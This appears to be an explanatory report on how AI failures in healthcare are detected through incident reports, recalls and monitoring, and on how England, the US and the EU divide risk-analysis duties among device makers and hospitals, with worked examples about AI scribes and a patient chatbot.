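Incident reports can reveal errors that nobody expected, while audits find the errors that auditors are looking for. *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* (Jabin, 2026) describes incident reports as one of the few practical ways to learn about rare but serious events. Their weaknesses include under-reporting and uneven quality. Other sources reveal different problems. Routine staff debriefings, for example, tend to reveal problems with teamwork, while incident reports more often concern care processes and patient flow.

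AI errors are easy to miss or misclassify. If an AI error in a note leads a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug, the incident report may mention only the prescription. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to define an AI-related safety event, consider adding AI categories to their reporting systems, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. It also recommends comparing a product's performance in use with the vendor's figures.

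Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that each report record the product and version, the clinical setting, the system's input and output, what the user did, and what happened next. Where possible, they also want it to include how many times the system was used. A hospital can usually supply this number because it knows how many notes its AI scribe drafted. If staff report four wrong drugs in 10,000 notes, the true rate is at least that high and could be much higher.

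### Why national figures give no rate

National databases rarely have that denominator. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 9% described effects on the delivery of care and 4% described near misses. The 16% is a share of reports, so it doesn't measure how often the devices harmed patients.

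Suppose one device has 10 reports from 10 million uses, and another has 2 reports from 10,000 uses. Someone who saw only the number of reports would worry about the first device, but the second is the greater concern because it has 200 times as many reports per use.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A system that identifies bacteria and an app that measures blood sugar accounted for 63% of them. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its table the four most reported product types make up only 82%. Either way, the reports cover a narrow part of medical AI. The paper also notes that a device may have many reports because its manufacturer is unusually diligent.

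None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional. Two were recorded as deaths, but in one the device was unrelated, and in the other nothing suggested it was involved. The system's three categories (malfunction, injury and death) also fit AI poorly, because a model that works well on average but badly for one group of patients may never malfunction in the usual sense.

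Totals vary between searches. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 events for 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death.

Recalls have similar limits. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled by the end of August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. The most common type of problem, affecting 12 of the 43, was with how people used the device. The two safety databases the researchers searched contained no reports for 22 of the 43, so a hospital that relied on those databases would have had no warning.

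The 4.8% is not a failure rate either, because some of the 903 devices had been on the market for many years and others for only a few weeks. Recalls also vary in seriousness, and a fault that nobody notices won't lead to one. A different study, reported by Healthcare Dive, counted 182 recall events across 60 of the 950 devices authorised by November 2024, and about 43% of those events occurred within a year of authorisation. The figures are dated, since the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, according to HealthDay (2026), and they leave out AI that isn't authorised as a medical device, such as general chatbots.

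### ECRI's reporting channel and survey

In August, ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI errors and near misses explicitly. The network has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the person who sent it, and informs manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators if it identifies a safety risk. This could help one hospital learn from a fault at another, but the reports will still lack a reliable count of how often people use each product.

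ECRI also published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. Respondents had encountered ambient scribes more often than any other AI tool (37%).

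These are percentages of respondents, so they don't show how often AI makes errors. A respondent who saw one wrong output counts the same as one who saw a hundred, and two colleagues may have reported the same event. The announcement doesn't explain how ECRI chose the respondents or mention any check on whether the outputs were really wrong. People who have had problems with AI may be more likely to answer.

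The 35% who were unsure whether they had seen an AI error may be the most useful result. Many of these people are responsible for safety in their organisations, so their reporting systems probably miss some errors. ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* reports a separate poll in which 7% of people at a webinar knew of a case at their facility where AI could have contributed to actual or potential harm.

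### From an incident back to the threat model

When something goes wrong, the team should find out whether the hazard was in the log, whether its controls failed, and what else could fail for the same reason.

Suppose a new patient receives hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine because of a note the scribe drafted. The hazard is already in the log as H-014. If it weren't, the team would add it and ask why the original analysis had missed it. Perhaps nobody from that clinic took part, or the team skipped a guide word. Either could have caused the team to miss other hazards too.

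The team then examines the two controls that failed: the clinician overlooked the error, and the software didn't highlight it. The software checks the draft against the patient's medication list, but new patients don't have a list yet, and the team had tested the check only on patients who did. If a fifth of patients have no list, the check finds 40% of the errors that clinicians miss, rather than the 50% assumed in the log. This raises expected harm from the log's 0.5 patients a month to 0.6. For new patients, the risk is twice the log's estimate because the check doesn't protect them at all.

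Next, the team looks for anything else that depends on the medication list. Drug interaction warnings and an LLM that reviews prescriptions may also fail for new patients. One incident can therefore change several entries in the log. The hospital might require a pharmacist to confirm a new patient's drugs before the clinician signs the note. It could also track the share of notes for which the software has no medication list to check, and search for earlier notes with the same problem.

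Sometimes the controls worked as well as the team expected, and the incident was part of the risk it had accepted. The team then has to judge whether such incidents are happening more often than predicted. If the estimate in the log is one harmed patient every two months, the chance of two or more in any given month is about 9%, so two could easily be bad luck. Three or more would happen by chance in only about one month in 70, so seeing that many would be a good reason to suspect that the estimate is too low.

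### Monitoring systems that patients use alone

A company that runs a chatbot can read the conversations if its privacy rules allow, but it rarely learns what happened to the patient. It can still monitor the chatbot's behaviour, for example by testing it after every update on a fixed set of scripted emergencies and slight variations of each. Such tests could have revealed how unreliable ChatGPT Health's crisis banner was. The company should keep some of the scripts from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to pass them.

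In real conversations, the company can measure how often the chatbot asks about breathlessness when someone mentions a swollen or painful calf. It can also track the share of conversations in which the chatbot recommends urgent care. If that share drops from 8% to 5% after an update, the company has good reason to investigate, even though it doesn't know which figure is closer to correct. Reviewers should read some long conversations in full, because harmful advice can build up through replies that look acceptable one at a time.

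Follow-up messages can give some information about outcomes, but the people who reply may not be typical. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people to stay at home, and 300 answer a message two days later. Three of them went to hospital, which suggests a rate of 1%. If 3% of the people who didn't reply also went, the true rate is 2.4%. Someone in intensive care is unlikely to reply, so the error will probably make the chatbot look safer than it is.

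A hospital or insurer that offers a chatbot to its own patients can, with their permission, check how many of those told to stay at home needed emergency care within the next three days. Emergency departments could also ask patients whether they consulted a chatbot before they came. This would uncover individual cases to investigate and report, but it couldn't show how many people had received the same advice and recovered.

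A company whose software renews prescriptions can track whether patients keep collecting their medicine and how often doctors disagree with a renewal. It can't measure disagreement once doctors stop reviewing the decisions, so it would have to keep sending them a random sample of decisions to review.

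## Who must do this analysis, and what do the rules leave out?

No single organisation knows enough to build a complete threat model. The company that makes a clinical AI system knows what data the model learned from, how it performed in testing and what the next update will change. The hospital that uses it knows how many nurses work at night, how long the pharmacy takes to fill orders and whether doctors read documents before signing them.

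The maker and the hospital can each do a competent analysis and still miss some hazards. In the invented scribe example, the maker might list "the clinician reviews every note" as a control and assume from its own tests that clinicians catch 80% of wrong drugs. But in the hospital's late clinics they catch only 40%. The maker doesn't know about the late clinics, and the hospital doesn't know that the maker's risk estimate depends on the 80% figure.

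Medical device regulators deal mainly with manufacturers. Dixon, in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead*, lists questions that may fall outside the scope of the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). These include whether staff have found unsafe workarounds and whether a tool has shifted work to another part of the health service.

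### What device makers must do

Device law in the UK, the EU and the United States makes manufacturers responsible for managing risk, usually under ISO 14971. But manufacturers don't have to share their risk files with hospitals, as Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*. They only have to disclose the residual risks, in the instructions, manual or labelling. A hospital might therefore learn that the software can miss small tumours, but not which controls the manufacturer was relying on.

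In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. It adds guidance but no new requirements. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF considers the most useful part of the specification to be a 15-row table that traces hazards such as poor data and over-trust to harm and possible controls. The specification sets out six levels of autonomy, and it treats retraining a model and letting it learn continuously as separate choices with different risks.

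The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote in February, recommends a risk team that includes people who understand model development, IT security, usability and the clinical workflow. It also advises makers to decide what performance is acceptable before they test the model, so that the results can't influence the decision.

The guidance is less helpful on numbers. NSF notes that the guidance doesn't fully answer questions it raises, such as how many patients to test and how much drift should trigger action.

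It also excludes devices that use LLMs or generative AI. Makers of these devices must still manage risk, but they have to work out for themselves how to handle hallucinations, prompt injection and answers that vary from run to run. The boundary is hard to draw, as NSF points out, because an LLM is itself a machine learning model. Suppose a radiology product uses a generative model to clean up noisy scans and an ordinary classifier to look for tumours. Its maker must decide which parts the guidance covers and justify that decision in the risk file. The maker could still use the hazard table for the excluded part, but the guidance assumes a model with a limited range of outputs and a known right answer.

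### England's two standards

Under DCB0129, the maker of a health IT system must keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician who oversees the work. Under DCB0160, the care organisation must do the same for its own setting. The maker must give the organisation its safety case report, including any controls it expects staff to operate. In the scribe example, the hospital would learn from this report that the maker relies on clinicians' review, and could then test that review in its late clinics.

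Both standards cover only risks to patients, and neither applies to medical device software that stands alone, outside a health IT system, according to Shahidipour. A scribe built into the patient record therefore comes with a safety case that the hospital can read, even if the scribe isn't a medical device, but the hospital has no right under DCB0129 to see a safety case for a stand-alone image reader, which is a medical device. If the skin tool described earlier were stand-alone, DCB0160 would not require the hospital to ask whether its clinic could handle 80 urgent referrals a week, and the maker would be unlikely to know.

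The standards also have less legal force than their wording suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies currently have to "have regard to" them, although Shahidipour calls them mandatory. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a stronger duty to comply and allowed it to cover IT suppliers. Future versions of the standards will probably use these powers. For now, much of the pressure on suppliers comes from NHS buyers, who routinely check for DCB0129 compliance.

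The current versions of the standards date from 2018. NHS England is reviewing them because they don't adequately address the risks of AI and suppliers now release small updates continuously instead of delivering one finished system. In 2025 it held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists. All of them wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and there was wide support for stricter rules where the risk is higher. They identified gaps in AI governance, interactions between complex systems, cooperation between organisations and monitoring after launch. They also thought the current ways of enforcing the standards were inadequate.

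A public consultation on the standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The health technology news site HTN reports that the consultation covered whether other standards should replace DCB0129 and DCB0160, and whether the two should apply to medical devices and include cybersecurity. NHS England has promised a report on the responses but does not appear to have published one by December, so the 2018 versions still apply.

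### Are ambient scribes medical devices?

In Great Britain, whether an AI scribe is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) gives nine examples. A scribe is not a device if a clinician reviews its output and its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation, organise the information, suggest codes for conditions the speakers named, or draft a letter. It is a device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests by itself.

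Marketing can also turn a scribe into a medical device. Two of the examples describe scribes with identical functions, but one manufacturer claims its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", so that product is a device. A disclaimer doesn't help if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

Devices then fall into classes by risk. Most products in Class I, the lowest, don't need certification by an outside body. Software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis belongs in at least Class IIa, which requires independent certification. The MHRA places a product in Class IIa if it analyses a consultation to estimate the probability of a disease and clinicians are meant to rely on the estimate when choosing treatment.

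Under this guidance, the LLM that drafts discharge summaries in the FMEA example is not a medical device, although a patient could die if it left out that the ward had stopped a blood thinner. The MHRA treats such drafting as administrative because the software presents existing information for a clinician to check. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians disputes this, arguing that selecting what is important enough to include in a summary involves judgement, even when a scribe does it. Omissions in a draft are hard to spot, which supports the College's point.

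The decision also relaxed an earlier NHS rule that required a company to register its product as a Class I device before joining the national list of scribe suppliers. Registration made the company responsible under device law for managing risks and reporting serious incidents, though it did not involve an independent inspection. The list offers limited reassurance because suppliers certify themselves, as Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* explains.

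Much of the responsibility now falls on the organisations that use scribes. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA, tells NHS boards to make sure that staff are trained, incident reporting is clear and someone monitors the risks. Boards should also check whether new features could make the scribe a medical device. Their contracts should give them the right to monitor performance and manage changes, including the supplier's updates to the AI model.

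### The United States

The FDA can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a device. Congress has excluded administrative software, electronic patient records and some software that advises clinicians from that definition. An ordinary AI scribe is therefore probably outside the FDA's authority, though this depends on its functions.

The exclusion for clinical advice has four conditions. One, described in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, so an image reader is a device. Another is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for the advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* reports that software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk can qualify for the exclusion, but that it would be a device if it predicted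 an imminent event. By the same reasoning, a sepsis alert is a device.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that gives one recommendation instead of several options. The agency will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). But the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In November, Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) still treated the January guidance as current.

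An LLM that advises clinicians could meet these conditions and still be dangerous. If the LLM that recommended restarting a frail woman's heart drugs had cited the guideline, a doctor could have reviewed the basis for its advice and found nothing wrong, even though the advice didn't suit the patient. The exclusion also depends on whether clinicians can review the advice, but the experiments on automation bias show that they may not review it effectively.

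Makers of software that does count as a device must do more. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of which the FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. If a device can connect to the internet and could be open to attack, its maker must submit a plan to find and fix security weaknesses. Makers can also submit a plan for future changes to the model, and changes that follow an approved plan don't need a new application.

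In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. According to the FDA's summary, the draft recommends what information to submit and how to manage design, deployment and maintenance. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* put the final version on the "B-list" for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and the agency publishes documents on that list only as resources permit. Even final guidance would not be binding. The FDA also has no counterpart to DCB0160, so it does not require a US hospital that installs an authorised sepsis alert to analyse how the alert will work on its wards.

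Consumer chatbots are harder to classify. The exclusion covers advice to health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that device policies apply to software for patients or caregivers if it meets the definition of a device. A chatbot sold to diagnose illness would meet that definition, but a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose may not, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

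The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device. In March, the FDA gave one patient-facing app, from RecovryAI, a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up review but does not authorise the device.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. In its discussion paper, the agency proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on knowledge and safe behaviour, then in real or realistic clinical conditions. It asks whether advice to patients is inherently riskier than advice to professionals.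 The paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything.

### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The maker must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and keep the analysis up to date while the system is in use. The maker can combine this analysis with the risk management it already does under device law.

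These high-risk duties have not started yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, device makers follow device law alone.

Hospitals that use high-risk systems will have to follow the instructions, monitor how the systems work and assign competent people to oversee them. Unlike DCB0160, the Act does not require hospitals to write their own hazard log or safety case.

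### Five systems under three sets of rules

The table shows who must analyse the risks of five typical systems as of December 2026. Individual products may differ, because their status depends on their functions and what their makers claim.

| System | England | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone image reader | The maker, under device law; neither DCB standard applies | The maker, under device law | The maker, under device law, and under the AI Act from August 2028 |
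| Sepsis alert in the patient record | The maker, under device law and DCB0129; the hospital, under DCB0160 | The maker, under device law | The maker, under device law, and under the AI Act from August 2028 |
| Scribe that only summarises | The maker, under DCB0129; the care organisation, under DCB0160 | Probably nobody under FDA rules | Probably nobody under device law or the AI Act's high-risk rules |
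| LLM that suggests diagnoses to clinicians | The maker, under device law; both DCB standards also apply if it is part of a health IT system | Nobody under FDA rules if it meets all the conditions for exclusion; otherwise the maker | The maker, under device law, and usually under the AI Act from August 2028 |
| General consumer chatbot with no medical claims | Usually nobody | Usually nobody under FDA rules | Usually nobody under device law or the AI Act's high-risk rules |

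The last row would change if the maker promoted the chatbot for diagnosis. In Britain the chatbot might then need independent certification, because the MHRA says even a tentative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a lay person. The rules for patient-facing systems can therefore be stricter than those for clinician-facing ones, but only once the product counts as a medical device.

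### Should low-risk software face lighter rules?

The main argument for light regulation is that delay also harms patients. If an AI scribe saves 2.5 minutes per note, a group of hospitals that writes 10,000 notes a month gains about 417 hours a month, enough for 2,500 ten-minute appointments. A year's wait for approval would mean 30,000 fewer appointments, and clinicians might have caught serious illnesses at some of them. Strict rules can also discourage companies from developing useful products. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support raised this objection to conditions that they believed went beyond the law.

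Clear rules also help buyers and sellers. Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* reports that the MHRA's guidance on digital mental health products had left suppliers unsure about the status of scribes since February 2025. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the industry body techUK welcomed the MHRA's new guidance on scribes for its clarity.

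Opponents reply that light regulation passes the work of checking a product to people who are less able to do it. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the MHRA's decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, partly because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The Royal College of Physicians also warns that serious incidents could damage public confidence and lead to harsher rules later, so light regulation now might eventually slow adoption.

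Neither side needs to take an extreme position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that rules badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. The College supports rapid adoption.

Separating the work of analysing hazards from the wait for approval makes the dispute easier to settle. The hospital group would recover the 80 to 120 staff hours of a small first FMEA in about a week of using the scribe, so staff time is a weak reason for it to skip the analysis. A practice with two GPs who each see 25 patients a day would need about ten weeks, and thousands of practices would repeat much of the same work. For these practices, it makes more sense for the maker to do and share the general analysis, and for each practice to check only what differs locally.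 DCB0129 already works this way for health IT. Extending it to stand-alone devices would close one of the gaps in the table without adding an approval step.

The UK may move in this direction. A National Commission set up to advise on the regulation of AI in healthcare received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and 73% disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

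In September 2026 the Commission published 44 recommendations. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that one is for contracts to state which duties fall to the manufacturer and which to the healthcare provider, including who supplies each risk control. Others call for more monitoring after launch and for plans that let manufacturers agree changes to a model in advance. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that all 44 have been accepted, but they still have to become rules.

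A contract could close the gap in the scribe example if it stated the catch rate the maker assumed and required the hospital to measure its own. It would not help the man with the sore calf, because he uses the chatbot directly, without a hospital or clinic involved.
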